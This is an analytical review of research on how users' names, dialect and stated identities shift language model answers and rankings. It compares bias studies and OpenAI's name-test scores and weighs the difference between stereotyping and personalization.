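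An average difference of 0.1% can hide larger differences on particular requests. Many prompts have no stereotyped answer. For example, GPT-4o mini gave Melissa and Anthony the same answer to "What is 44:4". Suppose 995 of 1,000 requests are like that, and on the other five, women get the stereotyped answer 60% of the time and men 40%. The average difference is then 0.1 percentage points, although the difference on those five requests is 20 points.

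Eloundou and colleagues rated GPT-4o mini's answers on nine qualities, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, and found no significant differences between genders or racial groups. They also mention an experiment by Morehouse and colleagues (2024) in which cover letters that GPT-4 wrote from a template did not differ significantly in quality.

Differences in style were tiny. When the judge had to choose which of two GPT-4o mini answers used simpler language, with ties counting as half, it chose the one for the woman's name 52.1% of the time. In stories, the main character was more often female if the user's name was female (52.7%). For race, the largest reported splits were 51.1% to 48.9%, for milder language and for conciseness in the comparison of Asian and white names. No difference between Black and white names was statistically significant. With 20,000 to 100,000 prompts per comparison,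 even a shift of less than one percentage point can be statistically significant, though people may not notice it. Human raters' judgements of which answer was simpler had a correlation of only 0.48 with GPT-4o's.

How the name reached the model made a bigger difference. Harmful stereotypes in GPT-4o mini's answers were roughly twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions (the slope across the 66 tasks was 2.15). Tasks that produced more stereotypes with one method generally produced more with the other. A likely reason for the lower rate with custom instructions is that the message accompanying them plays down the profile's relevance. Xu and colleagues' prompt does nearly the opposite by instructing the model to rank items for the named user.

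### Race, restaurants and the AI judge

Racial stereotypes got lower ratings than gender stereotypes in most domains. Travel was the exception, with slightly higher ratings for race, and restaurant recommendations stood out. For example, the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. Recommending restaurants is also one of the tasks in the study closest to what a recommender system does, so the low average for all chats is weak evidence of how names affect recommendations.

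The gap between men's and women's names was largest among white-sounding names and smallest among Asian-sounding ones. A test that uses only white-sounding names, such as Jack and Sophie, may therefore overstate the gender stereotyping that a typical mix of users would experience.

The racial results are less certain because the judge agreed less with people. Eloundou and colleagues had paid raters from varied backgrounds assess a sample of answer pairs and compared their average ratings with GPT-4o's:

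| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Same direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The last column looks worse than it is, because when both ratings are close to zero, it hardly matters whether they are on the same side of it. But a correlation of 0.34 is weak, so GPT-4o could have missed stereotypes about Hispanic users that people would recognise, or flagged ones that they wouldn't.

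The researchers tried judges from other companies and concluded that these did not agree substantially better with people. That is true for gender, but for Hispanic names the largest Llama 3.1 model had a correlation of 0.69, about twice GPT-4o's 0.34. The samples were small (a correlation of 0.34 with the reported p-value of 0.024 implies about 44 pairs), so luck may explain some of the difference. Still, a second judge would have been worth using for the Hispanic comparison.

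Some gaps would remain even with a perfect judge. All the prompts were in English, and the name statistics came mostly from the United States. Swapping names doesn't change the request, so the method can't detect whether a model responds worse to one group's topics or writing style.

### The name test in 2026 models

OpenAI now runs a version of this test on new models, as described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published in July. The user opens with "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian", the model greets the user by name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o again judges the differences. The names signal only male or female, so the test no longer covers race.

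There are over 600 prompts, and OpenAI chose them because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. It considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary use and therefore divides the result by ten. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives the scores of four models:

| Model | Published score | Rate on the hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 10.0% |
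| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 11.2% |

The last column reverses the division. On requests chosen to bring out the problem, names still produced a net harmful difference in about one in ten pairs of answers. The scores also show no clear trend from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on a par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the two models in between. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI charts that model's scores without commenting on whether they rose or fell.

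The published scores of about 1% are roughly ten times the upper limit that Eloundou and colleagues found for random chats in 2024. This probably doesn't mean that newer models are worse. Dividing by ten only roughly corrects for using prompts picked for their high rates of bias, which may be far more than ten times the rates for ordinary prompts. The name is also more prominent in the new test, because the user has just stated it and the model has repeated it. The scores are useful for comparing models on the same prompts but are a poor estimate of how often users encounter a stereotype.

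OpenAI doesn't publish the test with every release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the versions ChatGPT users received in August, has no section on bias.

### Why the sizes differ so much

A recommender has to put one item first even when two suit a user equally well, so a slight association with the user's name can decide the order. Most chat requests don't involve this kind of choice. Someone who wants a bug fixed or a sum worked out needs the same answer whatever their name is, and these requests bring the average effect of names closer to zero. If Eloundou and colleagues had tested only news rankings, they would almost certainly have found more differences, though not necessarily more harmful ones.

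Lowering the temperature setting can magnify a name's effect when two options are nearly tied. A temperature of T raises the odds between two possible next tokens to the power 1/T. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model would put the football story first in 52% of answers for Jack and 48% for Sophie. At 0.8, the setting in OpenAI's study, the figures become 52.5% and 47.5%. At 0.2, which Xu and colleagues used, they become 60% and 40%. At zero, the setting Sah and colleagues chose for Gemini, Jack always gets the football story first and Sophie never does. Low temperatures therefore make striking single examples easier to find. Averages over many lists should vary much less, because at a low temperature the name has almost no influence wherever the model already has a clear favourite.

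The studies also define an effect differently. Jaccard similarity falls whenever one film replaces another, even if no one could say which group the change favours. OpenAI's score counts a difference only if the judge rates it as a harmful stereotype, and then subtracts cases where the stereotype is reversed. Suppose a model recommends one heist film to Jack and another to Sophie. Andre and colleagues would count that as divergence, while Eloundou and colleagues would almost certainly score it as zero. Neither choice is wrong, but a divergence of 0.55 and a stereotype rate of 0.1% measure different things.

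A small percentage difference also matters more in some recommendations than in others. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues, which found that models' salary recommendations varied by up to 5% between groups. On a salary of $80,000, that is up to $4,000 a year, while a 5% change in the mix of films on a list would hardly matter.

The age of the models explains part of the remaining difference. Xu and colleagues relied on GPT-3.5, which had the highest rate of harmful stereotypes of the six models in OpenAI's study. The skews they found are therefore weak evidence of how much names affect rankings by 2026 models. OpenAI's newer results don't measure this effect either, because a low rate of harmful stereotypes in fairy tales and cover letters doesn't show that a model would order Jack's and Sophie's news in the same way.

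## What a name tells a model, and why other cues give other results

A first name carries several kinds of information. To an American reader, and probably to a model trained on a lot of American text, "Lakisha" suggests a Black woman born in the 1970s or 1980s. It also hints at country and class, and it is much rarer in print than "Emily". If a model ranks jobs differently for Emily and Lakisha, a tester can't attribute the difference to race without ruling out the other differences between the names.

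### Emily, Lakisha and Kerri

Emily was the most popular name for newborn American girls around 2000. Lakisha was never nearly as common and belongs mostly to women born in the 1970s and 1980s, so the two names differ in typical age and frequency as well as race. Kerri would be a better match for Lakisha. Most women called Kerri are white, but the name was also never among the most common and belongs mostly to women born in the same decades.

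Suppose a model ranks a job opening first in 60% of runs for Emily and 48% for Lakisha. Testing Kerri, another white-sounding name, helps show whether race explains the 12-point gap. If the figure for Kerri is 50%, 10 of the 12 points separate two white-sounding names, which leaves 2 points for race and any other difference between Kerri and Lakisha, such as class. If the figure for Kerri is 59%, race is a much better explanation.

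One pair of names is still too few. A balanced test needs many names per group, with similar birth years and frequencies across groups. Statistical adjustment can correct for some imbalance, but only if the groups overlap in birth year and frequency. If every Black name in the test is rare and every white name is common, running more prompts won't separate the effect of race from the effect of rarity.

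Xu and colleagues' name lists are not balanced in this way. They used 1,175 white names and 256 Black ones, and do not describe matching them by frequency, age or class. Race also overlaps with country in a worldwide list. A model might give a user called Kwame more political news because it associates the name with Ghana, where different stories matter. The names therefore produced the racial skews that the study found in news and job rankings, but possibly for reasons other than race.

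Balanced names help a tester find out which attribute the model responds to, and the remedy may depend on that attribute. To measure how differently a site treats its Black and white users overall, the tester should instead draw names in proportion to how common they are among those users, because a user called Lakisha gets the recommendations for that name, whatever the reason for them.

### 300,000 choices between two names

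Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate some of these attributes. They gave small open models a sentence with a blank, such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday", and asked which of two names fitted best. The names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. In half the rounds the two names had the same gender but came from different decades, and in the other half it was the reverse. The researchers shuffled the order of the names and collected 60,000 answers from each of five models. (The abstract counts six models, and two tables disagree about which versions of Llama and Gemma they used.)

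They then estimated how much each attribute affected the choice. The table summarises their coefficients, which are on a log-odds scale. Zero means no preference, and a negative number means a model leaned the other way.

| Preference | Average of five models | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First name shown over second | 1.83 | 0.91 | 3.09 |
| Female over male | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
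| 1980s over 2010s | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.64 |
| More popular over less popular | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| More typically white over less | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.19 |

The order in which the names appeared mattered far more than anything about the names. A coefficient of 0.91 means that the model chose the first name about 2.5 times as often as the second, and 3.09 means about 22 times as often. Gender came next, then age, popularity and race. (When Bhetwal and colleagues convert the coefficients into odds, they seem to double those for age, popularity and race but not the one for gender, so in their text gender looks weaker than age.)

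Race may have come last only because the test hardly varied it. The design controlled gender and decade but left race to the random draw. Names from a national top 500 are mostly typical of white Americans, so pairs like Emily and Lakisha must have been uncommon. Two of the five models also slightly favoured names less typical of white Americans, though the paper concludes that all five favoured typically white names.

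The preference for older names is partly good guessing. Someone who turns 45 in 2025 was born in 1980, so a name from the 1980s is the better answer. Other sentences mention a 20th high school reunion and a retirement account, which also suggest an older person. If more sentences had been like the one about starting high school, the average might have favored newer names. But age doesn't justify every association. The model from Mistral was more likely than usual to choose a woman's name for someone who "recently got in a fight with a spouse".

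These preferences show that the models associate names with situations, but not that a model would treat a user with a preferred name better. Some of the situations are unpleasant, such as a fight with a spouse, so being chosen isn't always an advantage. A user's name also doesn't normally compete with another name in the prompt, so a model could choose Jennifer over Kevin in most sentences and still rank the news identically for both. The set-up is closer to an employer asking a model to choose between two applicants, as Bhetwal and colleagues point out. The order in which the prompt lists the applicants should concern that employer more than their names.

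### Rare names and names in pieces

A name's frequency also affects how a model receives it. A common name is usually a single token, while a rare one may be split into two or three fragments that also occur in unrelated words.

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied four older models, including BERT and GPT-2. Names typical of women and of non-white Americans were rarer in the models' training text, and the models' internal representations of rare names changed less from one context to another. A model may rely more on a few memorized associations when a name is rare. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, separated the effect of the number of tokens in a name from the effects of race and gender, and found that each affected models' answers to questions about social situations. A comparison of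 common white names with rare Black names could therefore partly measure the effect of how the model splits names into tokens.

Bhetwal and colleagues found no relation between the number of tokens in a name and how often the models chose it. This is weak evidence against the earlier results, because Bhetwal and colleagues' lists left out the rare names for which splitting into tokens matters most. Even among popular names, the models preferred the more popular ones.

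### The "two to four times" claim

Xu and colleagues concluded that names cause more unfairness than direct statements of gender or race. They ran their ranking prompt with a name and again with a label such as "male" or "white" in its place, then compared the U values. U was about two to four times as high with names as with labels for gender and race, but about equal for continent.

The U values may be missing a division, but that would inflate both figures equally and leave this ratio unchanged. Other problems do affect the comparison. The news result for gender probably depends heavily on the doubtful jump in accuracy with women's names. Labels could also rearrange the lists more than names do and still get a lower U, because U can miss changes in the lists. And each group had hundreds of names but only one label, whose wording may have affected the results.

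The result for continent also needs an explanation, because if models were generally more careful with stated identities than with names, we would expect the same gap for all three attributes. Post-training may cover race and gender more thoroughly than geography, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

### Names, dialect, old conversations and labels

Two studies from January 2026 compared cues on a much larger scale, though neither asked models to rank anything. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The user asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer had broken the law. The questions were chosen so that the right answer didn't depend on race or gender. To signal that a user was Black, the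 researchers used one of four cues:

- a note in the format of a chatbot's memory, giving a name such as Tyrone
- a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English
- an earlier conversation between a Black American and a chatbot
- a memory note stating that the user was Black

For each question, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue. They then correlated these shifts for pairs of cues to see whether both cues moved the answers in the same direction. A correlation of 1 would mean the two patterns of shifts matched perfectly.

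| Comparison | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, names and labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, earlier conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, both with names | 0.99 |
| Black and white users, both with labels | 0.89 |

Changing the kind of cue thus affected the answers more than changing the user's race. Names produced almost no difference between Black and white users, while labels produced a somewhat larger one. The format probably explains part of this pattern. Every name appeared in the same kind of memory note, and the note itself may change an answer regardless of the name. Labels appeared in that kind of note too, which may be one reason why the results for names and labels agreed better with each other than with the results for dialect.

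The direction of bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model favoured Black users with at least one cue and white users with another, by margins that sampling error was unlikely to explain. Results for gender also conflicted in eight of the nine combinations. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that a test with a single cue would get the direction of racial bias wrong 32% of the time, if the direction found with most cues is treated as correct. Results for names rarely differed from the majority. But many of the differences between groups were small. Even in OLMo, which had the largest dialect effects of the three models, dialect changed outcomes by only 4% to 8%.

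The results differ partly because models often don't recognise the user's group. When the researchers asked directly for the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users as Black in 99% of cases with a label, but in only 9% to 36% with a Black name, depending on the list. Earlier conversations rarely revealed the user's race. The results also differ because cues change the prompt in other ways. A conversation adds length and new topics, and a translation into dialect rewrites the request itself. OLMo never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet dialect changed its answers, so it must have responded to the wording in some other way.

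Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, collected 10.5 million responses from seven models. The tasks included giving advice, judging medical claims, deciding who was at fault in a personal conflict and writing about political issues. They took names from North Carolina voter records, in which at least 90% of the people with a given name had the intended attribute. Each name or label appeared either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message.

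The researchers made 24 comparisons per cue, each between age, gender or racial groups on one task. Only one comparison showed a statistically significant difference between groups when names were in the system prompt, versus nine for conversations by real people and 20 for labels in the user's message.

The gap between one and 20 significant results is hard to dismiss, although the count doesn't measure how large the differences were and five names per group is a small sample. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats a user's unprompted statement of identity as a request for a personalised answer, and that information later in the prompt has more influence. Putting the name in the user's message moved answers further from the no-name answers than most other cues did. A tester who compared only "Jack" with no name could mistake this general effect of including a name for an effect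 of gender.

The position of the name may also help explain why these results differ from those of Xu and colleagues, whose prompt gave the name twice and told the model to rank items for that user. Their task was also more sensitive, since near-ties are common in rankings but rare in advice about chest pain. Their finding might therefore hold for rankings by models from 2023, but it has little support as a general claim about names and labels.

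### Gender in the grammar

In many languages, a user's grammar can reveal their gender without their giving a name or stating it. A Spanish speaker who writes "estoy cansada" (I am tired) is almost certainly a woman, since a man would write "cansado". Russian past-tense verbs also mark gender, so a man writes "я купил" for "I bought" and a woman writes "я купила". An English request for running shoes usually has no such marker.

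A site that removes names from its prompts would still pass these word endings to the model if it included users' own messages. New users with no history on the site might reveal their gender in their first sentence.

Grammar also isolates gender fairly well. Changing "cansado" to "cansada" replaces one letter and keeps the topic, length and style the same, whereas using a dialect or an old conversation changes all three. Unlike a name, the ending doesn't suggest an age, a class or a race. If a model reacted to "Sofía" but not to "cansada", a tester would have reason to suspect that the model was responding to something other than gender in the name, or that it had not picked up gender from the ending. The two studies above used only English prompts, so they can't show how this cue compares with names.

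### Does post-training teach caution only about stated identity?

If names did cause more bias than labels, post-training could plausibly explain why. Developers train models on examples that state someone's race or gender, and the models learn to be careful with words like "Black" or "woman". A name can convey the same information without the words that trigger this caution.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, call such behaviour performative compliance. In June 2026 they tested 14 models on 100 everyday dilemmas, each with one option that was better for a particular person. They either stated that person's race and gender or hid them in a logic puzzle. With the puzzles, the models' decisions turned against the person 4.4 percentage points more often than when race and gender were stated, while decisions in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The models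 nearly always solved the puzzles, so mistakes about the person's race or gender can't explain the difference.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the labels with names. For each model, they report a net score, which is the rate at which identifying the person turned decisions in their favour minus the rate at which it turned decisions against them. Nine of the 14 models had a lower net score with names than with labels, and the average fell from about +3 to −7 points. A negative score means that identifying the person turned decisions against them more often than in their favour, so a lower score does not necessarily mean less bias. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, fell from +11.4 to −17.5. In 11 of the 14 models, the score was further from zero with names.

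This is at most weak support for Xu and colleagues, because the net score is an average over all groups. If adding names made a model less favourable to every group by the same amount, its score would be very negative even though it treated no group worse than another. Chance would also often produce a result of nine out of 14. And the names belonged to people in the dilemmas, not to users asking for recommendations.

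Shafiei and colleagues looked for signs that post-training caused the gap between labels and puzzles. Models with more safety training had, if anything, slightly smaller gaps, although one might expect larger ones because removing the label could reduce their caution more. The researchers used only a rough three-point rating of safety training. They also tried puzzles about favourite numbers and letters, which require similar reasoning but contain nothing about race or gender. The effort of solving a puzzle accounted for most of the gap in the smaller open models, but the missing label seemed to matter more in the leading models.

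Some of the best evidence for caution about labels comes from *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on questions such as which of two people has trouble remembering things. In half the cases the text didn't contain the answer, and the model should have said so. The eight open models did this 87% of the time on average when the text stated people's identities, but only 27% of the time when it implied them with descriptions such as "has wrinkles" or "prays namaz". A bias score with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Neutral descriptions, such as having a blue pen, caused no such drop in correct responses. When the text did contain the answer, some models overcorrected for stated regions by choosing the answer that went against the stereotype, but they didn't do this for descriptions.

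But the "stated identity" cases in this test included some personal names. Vedula and colleagues conclude that models have largely learned to suppress stereotypes when a label or a name signals the group. In their opening example, Llama 3.1 8B declines to answer about a "Muslim" and about "Mohammed", but gives a stereotyped answer about someone who prays five times a day. Eloundou and colleagues also used names in their test when they found that reinforcement learning reduced gender stereotyping. Post-training therefore seems to reduce at least some name effects, so the explanation is too narrow if it covers only stated identity.

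Models may instead have learned to be cautious about the cues common in bias tests, which would include the names that researchers have used for twenty years. That would fit the small effects of names and the larger effects of dialect in the study by Tonneau and colleagues, but not the many differences that Weeber and colleagues found with plain labels. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same model each cue before and after post-training, but none of these studies did that.

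### The case against names as proxies

Vedula and colleagues chose descriptions because they consider names poor stand-ins for groups, and they give four reasons:

- Names can't represent some attributes, such as age or socioeconomic status.
- People may not read a name as the researcher intends. Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and Sameer may suggest a Hindu or a Muslim.
- One name conveys gender, religion, region and ethnicity together.
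- Researchers often take their lists from Western populations and don't check the associations with the people concerned.

The first objection is too strong. Names carry some information about age and class, though these signals are weak and vary by country. Bhetwal and colleagues could use names from the 1980s and 2010s to signal age because fashions in names change. The other three objections are sound, and the low rates at which GPT-5.2 recognised Black names illustrate the second well.

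Descriptions also have problems. Vedula and colleagues started with 140 and kept the 60 on which human raters agreed well enough. None of the descriptions for race passed, so the benchmark can't test race, the attribute for which researchers have relied most on names. Some of the remaining descriptions are hardly implicit. One cue for poverty is that the person "is homeless", which gives the model much more information than a typical user's profile would.

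The objections are strongest when a researcher wants to know what a model associates with a group, because a name that is a poor proxy for the group then gives a wrong answer. They matter less when someone wants to know whether a news site's rankings change with the account name. The name is then the input being tested rather than a proxy, so the tester can measure its effect without deciding which of its mixed associations the model used.

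## When using a name is stereotyping and when it is personalization

When a name changes a ranking, the change may or may not be a fault. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, follow social psychology in defining stereotyping as applying a group's typical traits to a person regardless of evidence about that person. Stereotyping in this sense doesn't require bad intent. Personalization is broader and means using personal data to adapt a service to its user. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, distinguish personalizing by category from personalizing by individual. Ordering Sophie's news by what she clicks on is individual personalization, while ordering it by her name is categorical.

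Stereotyping and personalization overlap, since a recommender that personalizes by category can also stereotype. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) also consider whether the user wants their identity to affect the answer.

### Four cases

| Case | Does the model disregard evidence about the user? | Did the user ask for it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restaurant list follows a surname | Not if it has no other evidence | No |
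| A college list follows a dialect | Possibly | No |
| A news order follows a first name despite a contrary history | Yes | No |
| A user states an identity and asks the model to use it | Not necessarily | Yes |

The restaurant case resembles a real example that involved first names. When users asked for a restaurant in San Francisco, GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested an Asian fusion restaurant to one called Quynh and an American one to one called Carole. Eloundou and colleagues showed raters a similar pair of answers, for Quynh and Anne. The average rating was 0.65, where 1 would mean that every rater saw a harmful stereotype, and the pair was one of the most extreme in their sample. A surname may be even weaker evidence of taste, because someone called Anne Nguyen may have taken the name when she married. But if the model has no other information about her, it isn't disregarding any, so Zhong and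 colleagues' definition doesn't clearly apply. The list is still suspect by Kantharuban and colleagues' standard, because she only asked for a restaurant.

In the college case, a student writes "I be in school" instead of "I am in school". The student may want a college where many people talk that way, or may just be typing as they speak. If this wording changes the list of recommended colleges while the grades, test scores and budget stay the same, the model has probably guessed a preference that the student never expressed.

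The news case is the clearest example of stereotyping. Jack has opened mostly pop stories, but the model still puts football first because he is called Jack.

A model can stereotype users even when they ask it to take their identity into account, because the request doesn't say how. When users stated their race in Kantharuban and colleagues' experiment, the models' explanations stressed "stem-focused" programmes for Asian students and "agricultural" ones for Black students. A Black student who wanted to hear about historically Black colleges might reasonably object to being recommended agricultural programmes.

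### The argument for counting the name

Eloundou and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, give arguments for and against letting a name's demographic associations change a chatbot's answers. They argue that a chatbot should avoid such differences because nobody can reliably infer a person's group from a name. But they also say demographic personalization could be justified in some contexts because it maximizes the user's expected utility, meaning that it gives the answer most likely to suit them. They don't decide between these positions, though they consider it reasonable for a chatbot to use a stored name to greet someone or fill in a form.

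The case for using the name in recommendations can be written as an argument:

1. Names correlate with groups.
2. Groups differ on average in what they choose.
3. A recommender should use all the evidence it has.
4. So the name should count.

The strength of the correlation depends on the group and the name. For each name in Eloundou and colleagues' gender test, more than 98% of American babies given that name since 1960 were of the same sex. The objection that names are unreliable is therefore weak for gender when the names are like these. It is much stronger for race, for unisex names and for users outside the United States. Correlations also change over time. Ashley and Leslie were once mainly men's names, and a model trained on old text may have learned some of that usage.

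A name that is an unreliable cue to gender should still affect a recommendation, but by less than a reliable one. Suppose men choose a football story over a pop story 55% of the time and women 45%. If names identified gender with certainty, the predictions for a "male" name and a "female" name would differ by 10 percentage points. If only 75% of people with "male" names are men, and 75% of people with "female" names are women, the predictions become 52.5% and 47.5%, a difference of 5 points.

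### Average differences and past exclusion

The second premise may be true for reasons that make it a bad basis for recommendations. Kantharuban and colleagues give the example of redlining, the practice of denying housing and services to minority groups outside certain areas of American cities. Where Black Americans live today partly reflects where they were once allowed to live. A model that recommends neighbourhoods based on where Black Americans live now treats the result of exclusion as a preference.

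Financial advice raises the same problem. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 responses from GPT-4o for invented Indian users. The prompts stated each user's gender and, in some versions, caste or district, but didn't include names, so the results show how the model treats explicit labels. GPT-4o had to estimate each user's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after giving advice.

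When only gender differed within each pair of profiles, GPT-4o assumed that men started with 60.1% more in total than women, an average of 264,700 rupees compared with 165,400. The medians were much closer, at 27,000 and 25,000 rupees, a gap of 8%. Most of the difference in averages must come from a minority of profiles with very large estimates, many of them probably for people of 70. After the advice, the gap in averages fell to 46.8%, but the gap in medians grew to 20%, so for a typical profile the model's projections added more inequality than its starting assumptions did.

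Mahajan also reports that the initial gap fell to 2.5% when the prompt named the user's district. This is doubtful evidence that the model's estimates depended on district instead of gender. According to the dataset description, the district profiles all had the same age, whereas the others ranged from 18 to 70 and had the largest gaps at the oldest ages. The paper's table of descriptive statistics also gives lower averages for women, which imply a gap of about 46% with the district and 48% without it. This conflicts with the reported drop unless the two tables cover different profiles.

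Some of the model's assumptions may be accurate on average. Mahajan argues that its estimates are plausible because they are higher for men, city dwellers and the educated, as in Indian survey data. But accuracy does little to justify these assumptions, because an adviser who assumes that a woman has little money may give her advice suited to someone with little money. GPT-4o more often steered women toward saving, self-help groups and home-based work, and men toward investing and starting businesses, according to an AI judge. Keyword counts showed little difference in topics, so this finding depends mostly on the judge, although a human review of 200 cases supported 97% of its assessments. If users followed such advice, it could help preserve the gender gap it was based on.

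A defender of the second premise can reply that not every average difference comes from exclusion, and that ignoring real differences has drawbacks too. Someone choosing a neighbourhood may want to live near a temple, a language school or relatives. But we can't tell from the average alone which differences reflect preferences like these.

### What a name is worth after ten clicks

The third premise, that a recommender should use all its evidence, is hard to reject outright. But it also implies that the recommender should weigh each piece of evidence properly, and a user's own choices are usually better evidence than a name.

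Suppose a site offers each user a series of choices between a football story and a pop story. As before, men choose football 55% of the time on average and women 45%, and assume that Jack's and Sophie's names reveal their gender. The probability that a user will choose football next is

estimate = (m × a + k) / (m + n)

where a is the group's average, n is the number of choices the user has made, and k is how many of them were football. The number m is the weight of the group average, measured in clicks. This is the exact Bayesian answer if individual tastes within each group follow a beta distribution, a standard way to describe how proportions vary. If people in a group have similar tastes, m is large. If their tastes vary widely, m is small.

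With m = 2, the estimates are:

| History | Jack | Sophie | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10.0 points |
| One pop story | 36.7% | 30.0% | 6.7 points |
| Eight pop stories, two football | 25.8% | 24.2% | 1.7 points |

With no click history, the name determines the order, so Jack sees football first and Sophie sees pop first. After one click on a pop story, both see pop first. That click moves Jack's estimate by 18 points, while his name moved it only 5 points from the overall average of 50%. After ten clicks, the name makes little difference.

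How quickly the name's influence should fade depends on m, the number of clicks the name counts for. At m = 2, individual men's tastes have a standard deviation of 29 percentage points around their average. If the standard deviation were only 11 points, m would be about 20, and the gap between the two users after ten clicks would still be 6.7 points, although pop would come first for both. Putting football first for Jack after eight pop stories and two football stories would be justified only if m were above 60. Men would then have to be so alike that nearly all of them chose football between about 42% and 68% of the time.

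The figures are invented, and they don't show whether language models actually give a user's history more weight than a name. But in this example, the two views disagree mainly about the first visit. The argument for using all evidence supports a difference between Jack's and Sophie's recommendations on their first visit and almost none after that. Counterfactual fairness requires the same result for both, even on the first visit.

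A site could also avoid most of the problem by asking new users to pick a few topics. Their choices would be better evidence than a name, and users would know they were providing it.

### Guessing for people who didn't agree

Using a name may override a choice the user has already made. For example, Sophie might leave the gender field in her profile blank because she doesn't want her gender to affect her recommendations, but the model might infer it from her name and use it anyway.

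*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) examines statistical models that let people opt out of reporting their group. The simplest approach is to guess the group of anyone who opts out. Predictions for these people may then be less accurate than those of a generic model that uses no group information, and a wrong guess can make them even less accurate. This objection to guessing applies even if privacy has no value.

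Most people wouldn't expect their choice of phone to reveal their race or gender, and they can change phones more easily than names. This weakens the argument that systems can use names without separate consent because they already use other signals that way, such as the type of phone or the time of day.

### A better average and the people it leaves out

Even if using the name improves recommendations on average, it may make them worse for some users. In the example above, putting football first for every new Jack would suit most of them, but about 43% would prefer pop. Those users would get a worse list than a random order would give them, because of what other men like.

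The cost can also fall on a whole group. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a simple model to screen people for sleep apnea, first without their sex and age group and then with them:

| Group | People | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
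| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Overall error fell, but error rose for young men and older women, probably because the model could add one fixed amount for sex and another for age but couldn't represent an effect specific to a combination of the two. The increases were about one extra mistake among the young men and three among the older women, so the table is better as an illustration than as evidence of a large harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the same pattern appeared in test data. A large language model can represent such combined effects, but that doesn't guarantee a gain for every group.

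Under one proposal, fair use of group information requires that each group get predictions at least as accurate as it would get without the information, and at least as accurate as it would get by claiming to be another group. If either condition fails for a group, its members would have a reason to withhold the information or lie about it.

The news rankings by Xu and colleagues, in which only women's names raised accuracy, meet the first condition because neither group of users got worse rankings than with no name in the prompt. But if the jump in accuracy is genuine, the rankings violate the second condition, because users given men's names would have got better rankings with a woman's name such as Sophie.

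Zhong and colleagues looked for the harm to individuals in a different task. They had seven models predict how each of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents answered 55 questions. The models received either no information about the person, a profile with details such as age, education, occupation and continent but not name or gender, or an invented conversation based on that profile. They measured accuracy by the correlation between the model's answers and the person's real ones.

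Profiles raised accuracy in five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27. They also moved the predicted answers toward the centre of the person's demographic group. GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to that centre than the person's own answers were in 80.8% of cases, compared with about 50% for the answers of another random member of the group. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by stereotyping.

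That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. A forecaster who knows only someone's group should predict something close to the group's average, just as the best estimate for a new Jack is 55%. Such predictions will nearly always be closer to the centre than real people are. Their definition of stereotyping also requires the model to disregard other evidence about the person, but the model has no evidence beyond the profile.

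The test with conversations is more relevant because it gives the model information more specific to the individual. The share of GPT-5.1's predictions that were closer to the centre fell to 32.4%. But its accuracy also fell, from 0.613 with a profile to 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after conversations about investments, both below the 0.584 it achieved with no information. The conversations made its answers less like the group's but did not bring them closer to the individual's. They were about jobs and money rather than values, so they may have contained little useful evidence. A click history in a news recommender is much closer to what the model has to predict.

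### Stated, implied and hidden identity

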